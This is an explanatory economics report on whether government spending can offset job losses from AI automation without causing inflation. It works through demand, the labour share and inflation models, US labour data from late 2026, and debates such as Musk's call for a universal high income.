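# Can Public Spending Offset Job Losses from Automation Without Causing Inflation?

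## What the question is, and the terms it needs

Automation is the transfer of tasks from workers to machines or software. It usually makes production cheaper, but people can lose their wages as a result. Governments can make up for lost wages by sending money to households, buying goods and services, hiring people directly, or cutting the taxes employers pay on labour. Economists call these measures fiscal policy, and have long argued over when they raise employment and when they mostly cause inflation, a general rise in prices. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has revived the argument, because AI may let firms automate a lot of office work that earlier software could not do.

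Suppose an insurance company buys software to settle claims and dismisses a claims handler. The handler spent nearly all her pay, some of it on a weekly meal at a restaurant. Without that pay, she stops eating there and puts off replacing her car. The insurer pays less for the software than it paid her, so its profits rise, but its shareholders are on average richer than she is and spend a smaller share of any extra income. Some of the money returns as spending when the software company pays its staff, and more may return if the insurer cuts its premiums or either firm invests. If all this spending adds up to less than the handler used to spend, the restaurant loses business and may dismiss a waiter, even though no software does the waiter's job.

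If the government sends the handler a cheque for most of her lost wage, she starts eating at the restaurant again, and it has a reason to rehire the waiter. The cheque does not bring back her job, because the software is still cheaper than she is. A public contract can give her paid work again, for example if the city commissions a survey of flood damage and needs people who can assess claims.

The effect of public spending on jobs and prices depends largely on whether the businesses that receive the money can supply more. A restaurant with empty tables, in a town with an unemployed waiter, will hire the waiter and serve more meals. A full restaurant, in a town where nobody is looking for restaurant work, can only make customers wait longer or raise its prices.

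### Spending, capacity and prices

Aggregate demand is total spending on goods and services by households, firms and government. A family's haircut, a bakery's new oven and a city's new bus all count towards it. The government's cheque to the handler does not count until she spends it, but the city's payment for the flood survey counts at once.

Potential output is what the economy would produce if everyone who wants work at going wages had it. For the restaurant, this is the number of meals it could serve with every willing cook and waiter on shift, say 100 an evening. Output can exceed potential for a while if staff work overtime. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), a theoretical paper, sets the threshold at the employment that households would choose if wages adjusted freely. Below that level some people are out of work against their will, and above it the labour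 market overheats.

Slack, or the output gap, is how far actual output falls below potential output. If a restaurant serves 80 meals when it could serve 100, 15 more diners would bring staff back to work and give the owner little reason to raise prices, but another 15 would strain the kitchen.

How much a cheque adds to spending depends on the marginal propensity to consume (MPC), the share of an extra unit of income that a household spends. A handler who spends $90 of an extra $100 has an MPC of 0.9. A shareholder who spends $20 of an extra $100 and saves the rest has an MPC of 0.2. When $100 moves from the handler's wages to the shareholder's profits, household spending falls by $70, not counting what firms do with the savings.

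The labour share is the fraction of national income that employers pay out as wages and other labour income. A bakery that has $100 left after paying for flour and power, and pays $60 of it to its staff, has a labour share of 60 percent. The US labour share fell to a new low of 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026). Automation can push the share down, but so can other changes, such as the growing market power of large firms, and the figure alone does not show how much each contributed.

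*Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026), a Bank of Canada paper, separates automation from augmentation, which makes workers more productive at tasks they keep. Software that drafts letters for a claims handler augments her work, while software that settles the claims automates it. The distinction is less clear for jobs than for tasks. If augmentation lets the handler settle twice as many claims but the insurer has no more to settle, a colleague may lose their job.

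The Phillips curve is the relation between slack or unemployment and inflation. When few people are looking for work, a café owner has to offer more to hire a barista, and the price of coffee goes up to cover it. Fornaro and Wolf use a simple version for wages:

W<sub>t</sub> / W<sub>t−1</sub> = ψ(L<sub>t</sub>)

Here W is the money wage, L is employment and ψ is a function that rises with employment. When everyone who wants work has it, ψ equals 1 and wages stay constant. Wages rise when employment is above that level and fall when it is below. In practice, money wages rarely fall. A café owner who loses customers is more likely to let one barista go than to cut everyone's pay, and Brault and colleagues build this downward nominal wage rigidity into their model. As a result, a fall in spending tends to reduce employment more than prices.

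Central banks, like governments, can respond to weak spending. A central bank can cut interest rates, which makes a mortgage or a new delivery van cheaper to finance. But it cannot usefully cut its rate below a point near zero, called the zero lower bound. If a bank charged savers 5 percent a year to hold their deposits, many would keep cash at home instead. At that bound, the government has to do more to support spending through fiscal policy. Well above it, the central bank can cut rates, or raise them if it thinks the government is spending too much. The United States was well above it in December 2026, when employers faced elevated interest rates and inflation, according to CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

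### Why people lose work, and what helps

The waiter lost his job because total spending fell. Economists call this demand-driven unemployment, and more spending from almost any source can cure it. The restaurant, the tables and the waiter are still there, so the extra money can put them back to work without raising prices much.

The claims handler may instead face structural unemployment, in which workers do not fit the jobs on offer. Perhaps the local hospital needs nurses and building firms need electricians, and she is trained as neither. Extra public spending would also raise demand for electricians, and their pay would rise long before she could become one. A rise in this sort of unemployment does not signal slack. Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised this possibility about AI in *Opening Remarks for the “AI and Productivity across the Economy” Panel*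 (2026). Training, help with moving house and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who accept a lower-paid job, suit her case better. One American wage-insurance scheme for workers displaced by trade raised the probability of employment by an estimated 8 to 17 percent, according to AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026). The same commentary concedes that the case for retraining is weakened because nobody is sure which industries workers should retrain for.

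In the hardest case, the handler might retrain as a bookkeeper, then as a legal assistant, and find each time that software does the work for less than she needs to live on. If this happened across most occupations, the demand for human labour would have fallen permanently. Public money could still replace her income and keep total spending up, possibly without inflation if machines could supply what she bought. But machines would do most of the extra work, and her job would not return. The proposals that AI Frontiers collects for this situation, including public stakes in AI firms and free public services, aim to give people an income or a living that does not depend on wages.

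Automation complicates even the definition of potential output, which counts the people who want work *at going wages*. If wages fell low enough, many people would stop looking for work. The economy would then be at its potential by this definition, and the unemployment rate would look healthy, even though people had lost their livelihoods.

These causes can operate together. AI Frontiers predicts that AI's effects will come in overlapping phases, starting with shocks to particular occupations, followed by a wider reorganisation and then a lasting change in the role of labour. It also cites research suggesting that up to 90 percent of automation-related job losses occur in the first year of recessions. If so, firms permanently automate jobs just as customers are spending less, and a recovery in spending brings back only some of the lost jobs.

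Whether public spending can offset job losses without inflation therefore depends on the mix of causes. Suppose a town has 100 people out of work, 60 because customers have cut back and 40 because no local vacancy suits them. Public spending large enough to employ 60 would find willing workers. A programme sized to employ all 100 would soon have employers bidding against each other for the same electricians, raising wages and then prices. Statistics give partial clues to the mix. A general shortage of spending lowers vacancies nearly everywhere and slows wage growth, whereas a mismatch between workers and jobs leaves unfilled posts and rising pay in some trades. If the need for labour fell permanently, people would probably leave the workforce while output grew and labour's share of income shrank.

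### The evidence in late 2026

Mass unemployment caused by automation was still hypothetical at the end of 2026. In November, 4.0 percent of the US labor force, or 6.9 million people, was unemployed, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

The unemployment rate fell because the labour force shrank, not because more people had jobs. In the household survey used to calculate the rate, the number of people with jobs fell by about 120,000 over the year, while the labour force, which includes everyone working or looking for work, shrank by about a million. In a separate survey of employers, payrolls had grown by an average of 67,000 jobs a month over the previous year, then fell by 6,000 in November.

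Economists read these figures differently. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) quotes Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics, who thinks the economy is at or near full employment and has few idle people left to hire. Prices had risen 3.7 percent over the year and hourly wages only 3.0 percent. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics also counted 4.5 million part-time workers who wanted full-time hours and 5.5 million people outside the labour force who wanted a job. Stronger demand might draw some of them into more work. Both groups shrank in November, though, which fits Weinberg's reading better than the view that discouraged workers form a hidden reserve of labour.

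Researchers have found only slight effects of AI in these totals. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) call the effects on the labour market "small and somewhat mixed" and find small effects on productivity too. Most firms use AI lightly or not at all. The reviewers find some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, and think most of the transition is probably still to come. They completed most of the analysis in June 2026, when adoption was growing rapidly. Meanwhile, AI had raised prices. Demand from data centres made memory chips more expensive, software prices also rose, and together these increases were large enough to raise headline inflation.

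Reports from employers also suggest change without mass dismissals. *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, draws on surveys of firms in New York and northern New Jersey. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts the job cuts that US employers announce. The November total of 75,321 was 71 percent above October's. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, the outplacement firm that compiles the count, attributed the rise to economic conditions and to companies reorganising around automation and AI. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, the most on record for their industry. Yet announced cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 were 41 percent lower than in the same months of 2025, and firms may carry out announced cuts slowly or not at all.

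Small measured effects do not prove that few jobs have been lost. Most studies compare occupations with high and low exposure to AI and find no clear difference in employment (a null result). In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) examine how large a job loss could fall within these studies' margin of error. Their benchmark assumes that every hour workers save with AI turns into lost employment. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, American workers aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, in 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours. They reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their working hours, or roughly a third of an hour for each hour of use.

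Meng and Chen then estimate q, the response of employment to AI use. An occupation's employment falls by a proportion approximately equal to q times the share of its work time done with AI. With q at 0.36, the benchmark in their main comparison, an occupation that does a tenth of its work with AI loses about 3.6 percent of its jobs. The employment data allow values of q up to 0.39, so the worst case of 0.36 is only just within the range. In a second comparison, the benchmark is 0.35 and the data allow values up to 0.45. The central estimates in both comparisons are slightly below zero, which would mean that the exposed occupations did no worse than the others.

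The result shows how imprecise the data are and is not evidence that the losses happened. It also rests on strong assumptions, including the same response in every occupation, and the authors made some of their choices after seeing the results. With 164 million people employed in November, losses of 1.4 to 2.2 percent would equal 2.3 to 3.6 million workloads. Losing that many jobs would be serious but far from mass unemployment. Because the unemployment rate was falling, most of the people affected would have had to find other work or leave the labour force.

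The strongest signs of harm are among young workers. Meng and Chen cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, revised in August 2026, that found a 19 percent employment gap for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations. The gap narrows once the researchers account for education, and part of it predates generative AI. Young workers in such occupations also fell behind during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, so weak demand for new hires, rather than automation, may explain some of the gap.

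Concern about the next decade goes well beyond what these measurements show. ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026) reported that more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 16 of them Nobel laureates, signed a letter in July 2026 warning that AI "could" bring large-scale job displacement. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, automation can cause a slump by weakening total spending, but they write that they are not predicting a slump or claiming that one is the most likely outcome.

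## How automation can reduce total spending

When the insurer replaced its claims handler with software, income moved from her to its shareholders. Fornaro and Wolf include the same transfer in a model of a whole economy and calculate how far output falls if neither the central bank nor the government responds.

### From lower wages to lower output

Nine-tenths of the households in the model are workers, who earn only wages and spend all of them. The other tenth are capitalists, who own all the capital. They enjoy holding wealth as well as spending it, and they save a larger share of their income as they grow richer. Firms make goods by combining many tasks. Some tasks require people, but machines can do the rest more cheaply, so firms use machines for those. An advance in AI raises J, the share of tasks that machines can do. Because firms spend the same amount on every task, J is also the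 share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and the labour share is 1 − J.

Suppose J rises from a low value, J<sub>l</sub>, to a higher one, J<sub>h</sub>. If output, Y, stayed the same, workers would cut their spending by more than owners raised theirs. Firms would respond by cutting production and staff, which would reduce wages again.

The fall does come to an end. Total spending consists of workers' consumption, which equals (1 − J)Y, plus owners' consumption and investment. It must equal output, so owners' consumption and investment must together equal JY, the owners' income. Fornaro and Wolf hold the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, at its old level. Owners' consumption then depends only on the value of their capital, which depends on what the capital earns, again JY. Investment just replaces what wears out. Only one level of JY makes the sums balance,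 whatever the value of J, so output has to fall as J rises:

Y<sub>h</sub> / Y<sub>l</sub> = J<sub>l</sub> / J<sub>h</sub>

In the paper's simulation, the capital share rises from 0.40 to 0.43, so output falls by 7.0 percent (0.40 / 0.43 = 0.930). The table shows where this loss falls, calculated for this report from the paper's parameters with the capital stock and money wages held fixed.

| | Before | After |
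|---|---|---|
| Capital share of income | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Wages, all spent | 60.0 | 53.0 |
| Owners' consumption | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Investment to replace worn-out capital | 29.3 | 29.3 |
| Output | 100.0 | 93.0 |
| Potential output | 100.0 | 100.6 |
| Employment (full employment = 100) | 100 | 87 |

The 7-unit loss of output builds up in rounds. Before output changes, automation moves 3 units from wages to profits. Workers spend 3 less, while owners spend about 0.14 more, because they spend about 5 cents of each extra dollar of profit. Sales therefore fall by nearly 2.9. Each unit of lost output then cuts wages by 0.57 and slightly reduces owners' spending, which lowers sales again. These later rounds more than double the initial loss.

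Employment falls by about 13 percent, more than output does, because the machines keep running and firms cut only labour. With everyone at work, the economy could now produce slightly more than before. Owners' income is unchanged, so they receive a larger share of a smaller total. Workers' total income falls by almost 12 percent. Those who keep their jobs earn about 1 percent more in real terms, so the people out of work bear the entire loss.

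### What the result depends on

Total spending falls in the example largely because the real interest rate is fixed. If the central bank cut its rate, owners would have less reason to save and investment would be cheaper for firms. With capital fixed, keeping everyone employed would require owners to raise their consumption from 10.7 to about 14, an increase of nearly a third. That is a large increase for people who like to save, but full employment would be easier to reach in practice because investment could rise too.

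When Fornaro and Wolf let investment respond and assume the central bank maintains full employment, AI causes a boom instead. Firms build the machines the new technology requires, and output ends 10 percent higher. Workers' consumption drops at first, because their share of income falls before the productivity gains arrive, but later rises above its old level. The same shock can lead to a boom or a slump, depending on how the central bank responds. The central bank may not be able to choose the boom, because automation can also raise prices for a while, and a large enough fall in demand can push the necessary interest rate below zero.

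If investment can adjust but the real interest rate stays fixed, output still ends up 7 percent lower. Firms want more machines because machines can do more tasks, but they also expect fewer customers. In this model the two effects cancel exactly, so the capital stock does not grow.

Other assumptions make the fall larger than it would probably be in a real economy. Workers in the model have no savings and cannot borrow, whereas a dismissed claims handler could live on her savings for some months. The model begins without taxes or unemployment benefits, but in a real economy benefits would replace part of her wage without any new law. It also leaves out foreign trade. The AI in the model only moves tasks to machines, and Fornaro and Wolf point out that if it also sped up scientific discovery, the prospect of faster growth could raise investment and owners' consumption enough to increase total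 demand. They call their numbers "highly speculative" and aim to show that reasonable values produce effects large enough to worry about.

### Why firms would not hold back

An employer who understood all this might still automate, because each firm in Fornaro and Wolf's model cuts its own costs and ignores the sales that other firms lose when its former workers spend less. Fornaro and Wolf call the result a "paradox of productivity", in which even some of the firms that automate can end up selling less.

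A model of competing firms, also from 2026, examines this decision more closely. A number of identical firms, N, sell to the same customers, some of whom are their own workers. Moving a task from a person to AI saves the firm s, the wage minus the cost of the AI. It also costs the industry ℓ in lost sales, because the displaced worker has less to spend. The size of ℓ is the wage, times the part of it that the worker does not recover through a new job or benefits, times the fraction of income that workers spend in the industry. Lost sales spread evenly over all the firms, so the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N. Fitting AI into the work also becomes more expensive as a firm automates more, at a rate k. Each firm therefore automates this share of its tasks:

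(s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms could agree to maximise their combined profit, each would count the whole loss and automate a smaller share:

(s − ℓ) / k

The model's main illustration has seven firms and an AI that costs 0.30 of the wage. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost income, workers spend half their income in the industry, and k is 1. With the wage set at 1, each automated task saves 0.70 and reduces the industry's sales by 0.35. Of that loss, 0.05 falls on the firm that automates and 0.30 on its six rivals. Acting separately, firms automate 65 percent of their tasks, but their joint profit would be highest at 35 percent. By this report's calculation, competition eliminates nearly three-quarters of the profit the firms could have gained from the technology. A firm that held back alone would forgo the savings and still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs.

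With more firms, each bears a smaller share of the lost sales, so excess automation grows. If the cost of adoption did not rise as firms automated more, and total lost sales exceeded the savings, firms would automate everything and all would earn less than if none had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by defecting but all are worse off when everyone does.

The six remedies give different results. The last column of the table shows this report's own calculations for the seven-firm example, where the excess starts at 0.30 (65 percent minus 35 percent).

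| Remedy | Effect on a firm's decision | Remaining excess |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining that doubles the income workers recover, to 60 percent | Each automated task destroys less spending | 0.17 |
| Basic income for everyone | None | 0.30 |
| Tax on profits | None | 0.30 |
| Workers receive all the profits | Some of each firm's gain returns as sales | 0.26 |
| Pact between six of the seven firms | Members count six-sevenths of the loss | 0.05 among members, but each gains by leaving |
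| Tax of 0.30 on each automated task | The firm pays for the loss it imposes on rivals | 0 |

Basic income does not change how much a firm chooses to automate, because everyone receives the same payment whether or not they lose their job. It raises sales by a fixed amount, and each firm gets a seventh of the increase however much it automates. Automating one more task still saves the firm 0.70 and costs it 0.05. A tax on profits doesn't change which choice earns the most either, because it takes the same fraction of whatever the firm earns. Benefits paid only to people who lose their jobs, however, reduce the spending lost with each layoff, so they belong with retraining in the table.

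These verdicts concern how much firms automate. Basic income does restore sales in the model, so its failure to slow automation does not show that public money cannot replace lost spending. The benchmark, the share of automated tasks that maximises the firms' joint profit, is the share a cartel would choose, and customers might well prefer the cheaper goods that competition brings. The calculation also measures money rather than the quantity of goods it buys, so it understates what better AI is worth to buyers. The trap would show up as profits falling across an industry during large-scale layoffs, and AI has not yet caused layoffs on that scale.

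### Cheaper goods, richer owners and new work

The general idea reached a wide audience through Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a fictional investment memo dated June 2028. In it, US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent. Companies lay off office workers, spend the savings on AI, lose customers because the workers have less to spend, and respond by automating more. Citrini calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction", but share prices fell sharply in the days after it appeared, and many economists and investment firms published rebuttals. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, replied with current economic data (Fortune, 2026). The economist Brian Albrecht went too far when he wrote, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, that basic price theory rules out such arguments and that almost no economists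 fall for them. Fornaro and Wolf published their model two months later, and it contains much the same chain of events, though interest rates can break it.

The oldest objection is Say's law, which holds that producing more also raises income, because every sale is somebody's income. Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), a post on an economics blog, applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human work. It argues that if AI greatly increases the supply of goods and its owners earn billions, prices must fall until most people can afford to buy a great deal. Reuters' *Policy bazooka could fend off jobless AI world* (2026) similarly argues that job losses on a huge scale would imply steep falls in the cost of goods and services, and so higher real incomes.

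The objection is correct as accounting, but people may not spend the income right away. An extra million that an owner saves supports jobs only if someone borrows it to spend or invest. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, the interest rate has to fall for that to happen. Lower prices help people who still have an income, but prices fall less if firms keep the savings as profit. Someone with no wage gains little from a cheaper restaurant meal, and their mortgage payment does not fall when prices do.

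Owners spend part of their gains, and the effect on total spending depends heavily on how much. Fornaro and Wolf assume owners spend about 5 cents of each extra dollar of profit, in line with evidence that rich households spend about 1 percent of additional wealth each year. If owners in the seven-firm illustration spent half their profits in the industry, each automated task would add about as much to sales as it removed (0.35), before counting the cost of installing the software.

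Displaced workers may also find new work. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) simulates an economy in which the labour share dips as AI spreads, then settles at about 40 percent if no new tasks for people appear and about 60 percent if enough appear to balance automation. In the running example, new tasks that brought the capital share back to 0.40 would remove the whole shortfall. Citrini Research counters that AI keeps improving at the tasks displaced workers would turn to. Past experience gives some support to both views. When automatic exchanges replaced American telephone operators over about twenty years, most of the operators found other jobs, but at lower pay. That lower pay could have reduced total spending a little even without any rise in unemployment.

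### When demand could collapse

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas assumes that AI has made output fall and asks what else would have to be true. He starts with an island where 100 workers and 10 owners live on fish and coconuts. Each owner wants 10 of each a day and no more. Once machines do all the fishing and harvesting, the workers earn nothing, and the owners buy only 200 of the 10,000 items the machines could produce each day.

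In the formal version, output equals a baseline amount of consumption divided by one minus the economy's average MPC:

Y = baseline consumption / (1 − average MPC)

In this example, workers spend 90 percent of each extra dollar of income and owners spend 20 percent. Workers receive 60 percent of income, so the average marginal propensity to consume (MPC) is 0.62, and baseline consumption of 38, which doesn't depend on income, supports output of 100. AI then cuts labour's share of income to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. The average MPC drops to 0.235. Because people already have most of what they want, cheaper goods raise baseline consumption only to 40, and output falls to about 52.

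How far the labour share must fall before output shrinks depends on how much more people buy when prices fall. By this report's arithmetic, if baseline consumption rises only to 40, output falls whenever the labour share ends below about 57 percent. If baseline consumption rises by half instead, the threshold is about 33 percent, and if it doubles, about 6 percent. Economists have little evidence on which case applies. Imas cites artificial light, which became tens of thousands of times cheaper after 1800 without becoming a large part of household budgets. But light is a single product, and people who had enough of it bought other things.

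The static version also assumes that money people do not spend drops out of the economy. Imas then adds investment to the model. Before AI, investment makes up 15 percent of output. After wages collapse, owners save so much that investment would have to exceed 50 percent of output to absorb their savings. Falling interest rates would normally encourage more investment, but if they reach a floor before investment has grown enough, output drops to about 37. So output collapses only if owners do not want to consume more and the economy cannot turn their savings into investment.

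Imas thinks these conditions are unlikely to hold at the same time. He expects jobs that need physical presence, trust or legal responsibility to keep the labour share from falling so far so fast. Owners would find new things to want, and firms would create markets for them. Governments would probably step in before output shrank. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he and Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, argued this more confidently. For spending to fall, they said, owners would have to reach a hard limit on consumption, and their savings would have to stay out of investment. Patel found the second condition especially strange, since such capable machines would be a strong reason to build more data centres.

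Trammell doubts that consumption has a limit, because people have invented thousands of new things to buy since medieval times. In Trammell's example, an economist in medieval Mongolia who knew only horses, yogurt and tents might have predicted that automation would soon give people enough of them, and that they would spend the rest of their money on singers. New products make a lack of demand for goods less likely, but they do not guarantee work for people. Trammell mainly predicts that spending will keep moving to new products that machines can make, so total spending could stay high while the labour share fell.

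The two sides are partly answering different questions. Imas and Trammell doubt that total output would shrink, but weak demand can cause unemployment even while output grows, if potential output grows faster. Imas accepts that weaker demand could slow growth and that a growing economy could still leave many people much worse off.

Automation can hurt workers even if spending never falls short. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) uses a model in which prices adjust freely, so there is no slack for public spending to fill. Automation lowers long-run consumption if it hits low-skilled workers hard, makes moving into skilled work more difficult, makes old equipment obsolete and enriches only a few owners. It raises consumption if productivity gains are larger and ownership is broader. Reversing only the assumption about moving into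 skilled work also raises consumption substantially. Bayraktar's rough indicators for the United States put the country near the boundary between the two outcomes. In the bad case, the economy produces too little because it has too little capital, and simply adding public spending would push up prices.

In an earlier model by Seth Benzell and colleagues, automation can also eventually lower national income, because young workers earn less and save less for retirement, which shrinks the stock of machinery. In one simulation, national income first rises 7.8 percent, then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting point. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, by contrast, the slump occurs because the rich save more, which holds down spending.

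### What earlier technology did to hours worked

Reuters adds that technology shocks have historically raised GDP. Statistical studies of the United States support this over several years but are less clear about the initial effects. In a 1999 study, the economist Jordi Galí separated technology from other causes of productivity changes by assuming that only technology can permanently change output per hour. He found that when technology improved, people worked fewer hours in the short run.

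Basu, Fernald and Kimball (2004), in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*, measured technology more directly. They removed the apparent productivity gains that come from firms working their staff and machines harder, along with distortions from market power and from adding up different industries. They found that when technology improves, firms immediately use less labour and capital and sharply cut investment in equipment and business buildings, while output changes little. After several years, inputs and investment return to normal and output rises strongly.

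One explanation is that prices adjust slowly. A firm that can make the same goods in fewer hours of labor needs fewer hours until customers buy more. If inflation barely falls, the central bank has no reason to cut interest rates, and spending does not rise to match what firms can now produce. This is similar to the fixed real interest rate in the slump example, but here spending lags even if no income shifts from workers to owners.

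Other researchers disputed the finding. *What happens after a technology shock?* argued that hours rise, and that the apparent fall came from how earlier studies treated slow, long-term movements in hours per person. *The response of hours to a technology shock* used a technology series constructed by Basu and colleagues and also found a rise. In reply, Fernald showed that the fall in hours reappears after allowing for changes in the trend growth of productivity. Further tests showed that the method producing a rise is sensitive to small changes in how researchers define hours. Galí's method also has weaknesses, because the data cover a short period and other events can have lasting effects on productivity. More recently, Olivier Cardi and Romain Restout have sought to explain why hours decline less after technology shocks than they once did.

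A temporary fall in hours seems more likely than not, but the evidence is too weak for a firm estimate. These studies also average over many kinds of technology, including some that augmented workers. AI that mainly replaced workers could reduce hours by more, and for longer if the labour share did not recover.

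## Whether cheaper production makes room for more spending

Basu and colleagues found that output catches up with better technology only after several years. If production does eventually become much cheaper, a government might be able to hand out money without raising prices. Tesla chief executive Elon Musk made that argument in an April 2026 post, reprinted in the magazine Reason's article *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'*. He wrote that a "universal HIGH INCOME", paid through federal cheques, was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI, and that it would not cause inflation because AI and robots would raise output "far in excess of the increase in the money supply".

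Elon Musk said on a podcast in November 2025 that output would probably outgrow the money supply within three years. He expected deflation and interest rates of zero after that (Pringle, 2025).

### Musk's claim in numbers

The claim relies on an old identity:

M × V = P × Y

In the equation MV = PY, M is the money supply (cash and bank deposits) and V is velocity, the number of times a year that the average dollar buys something newly produced. P is the price level and Y is real output. Each side equals total spending on output in a year, so the equation always holds. In the United States in 2025, M was about $22 trillion and V about 1.4, so annual spending was roughly $31 trillion.

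Suppose the government pays every American adult $700 a month with newly created money. This adds about $2.2 trillion a year, raising the money supply, M, by 10 percent. If velocity does not change, total spending also rises by 10 percent, and prices stay level only if output grows by 10 percent in the same year. If output grows by 2 percent, prices rise by about 8 percent. With the same output growth, a cheque of $2,100 a month, closer to a "high" income, would raise M by 30 percent and prices by about 27 percent.

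Musk expects much faster growth. eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* quotes him predicting output "several orders of magnitude higher" than today's. A thousandfold increase over thirty years would take growth of 26 percent a year. At that pace, the $2,100 cheque would raise prices by about 3 percent in its first year, and prices would fall from the second year on. His claim is therefore arithmetically sound if the growth comes before the cheques, but people who lose their jobs in 2027 would need money that year, even if robots don't raise output that much until later.

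The claim also depends on velocity staying constant. If the government taxes the insurer's shareholder $100 and gives it to the claims handler, the money supply stays the same, but household spending rises by $70 because the claims handler's MPC is higher than the shareholder's. Automation moves income from workers to shareholders, which lowers velocity. In the slump example, output fell by 7 percent even though the money supply had not fallen. Cheques could reverse that fall without much inflation because the economy would have slack, which is a different reason from Musk's.

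Velocity can also change quickly. In the United States it dropped from about 1.4 at the end of 2019 to about 1.1 in spring 2020, when households and firms held on to new money, and returned to about 1.4 by 2024. A government that judged its cheques by the first year's inflation could badly underestimate their effect on prices.

The payments can also affect output. The *Reason* article accepts that AI will push prices down, but argues that generous, unconditional payments lead people to work less just when they need to find new occupations. In the identity, M would rise while Y fell. This would matter a great deal while automation was limited and hospitals and building firms were short of staff, but little if machines did most of the work.

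In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, Karl Widerquist, a philosopher who has campaigned for a basic income for decades, calls Musk's inflation forecast possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking". He argues that a government could not count on it year after year and would at some point have to tax wealthier people to hold back their spending. He does agree with Musk that growth makes a given income cheaper to provide. He and the economist Jack Rossbach estimate that a basic income just large enough to end official poverty in the United States would cost 2.67 percent of GDP, compared with more than 9 percent half a century ago.

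### Why automation can raise prices at first

It seems obvious that a technology that cuts costs should cut prices. Fornaro and Wolf show that automation can do the opposite for a while if the central bank keeps everyone in work. With full employment and fixed money wages, the price level in their model is

P = W × L / ((1 − J) × Y<sup>p</sup>)

where W is the money wage, L is full employment, J is the capital share of income and Y<sup>p</sup> is potential output. The formula is the definition of the labour share, rearranged. The total wage bill, W × L, has to equal the labour share, 1 − J, of the money value of output, P × Y<sup>p</sup>.

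Automation changes both terms in the denominator. It raises potential output, which lowers prices, and shrinks the labour share, which raises them. Fornaro and Wolf call these the productivity effect and the displacement effect. In the running example, the capital share rises from 0.40 to 0.43, so the labour share falls from 0.60 to 0.57. Since 0.60 / 0.57 is 1.053, prices fall only if potential output rises by more than about 5.3 percent. The table gives this report's calculations for the example, from the moment of automation until firms have built the machines the technology requires.

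| With everyone at work and money wages fixed | Before automation | Before firms add machines | After firms add machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour share | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Potential output | 100 | 100.6 | 110 |
| Workers' total real income | 60.0 | 57.3 | 62.7 |
| Price level | 100 | 104.6 | 95.7 |

Prices first rise by about 4.6 percent, then fall to about 4.3 percent below where they started. The row for workers' income shows why they rise at first. Once machines take over some tasks, the same number of people have to work on the remaining tasks, where each extra person adds less output. Employers will hire all of them only if wages fall relative to the prices of what firms sell. In the middle column, real pay has to fall by about 4.4 percent. Money wages rarely fall, so prices have to rise instead.

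New machines eventually make each worker productive enough to reverse this. By the same arithmetic, the capital stock has to grow by about 11 percent before prices return to their old level, and by about 23 percent before potential output is up by 10 percent. The 11 percent increase equals about 22 units of output, or three-quarters of what firms in the example invest in a normal year, and firms need it in addition to their usual replacements.

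Suppose a government trying to offset job losses sent out cheques soon after the automation wave and got the amount exactly right, so that everyone was back at work and nobody was overstretched. Prices in the example would still rise by 4.6 percent. The rise would happen only once, but spread over three years it would add about 1.5 percentage points a year to inflation, and officials watching the figures could easily conclude that the government had overspent.

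When Fornaro and Wolf simulate a more gradual spread of automation, inflation jumps at first and later runs slightly below target. If the central bank instead holds inflation constant, it has to raise interest rates at the start, which causes job losses. The economy can therefore have rapid productivity growth, a weak job market and above-target inflation at the same time, a combination that central banks have seldom faced.

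The size of the first jump depends on how good the technology is. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call technologies that replace workers but raise productivity only a little "so-so technologies". Supermarket self-checkout is a common example. Fornaro and Wolf expect technologies like this to bring a bout of inflation, while a technology that greatly raised output from the first day would lower prices at once. The fixed money wage also matters a great deal, because prices would need to adjust less if a weak job market held pay down over several years.

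Slow adoption is another reason costs could rise first. In *Artificial intelligence and monetary policy*, Lenzu (2026) treats inflation as depending on whether firms' costs or their effective productivity grows faster. A firm that adopts AI may pay for software, training and reorganisation for a year before its output rises, and its unit costs go up in the meantime. If share prices have also risen in anticipation of the gains, a central bank faces rising costs and a fragile stock market at the same time, and Lenzu doubts that interest rates alone could deal with both.

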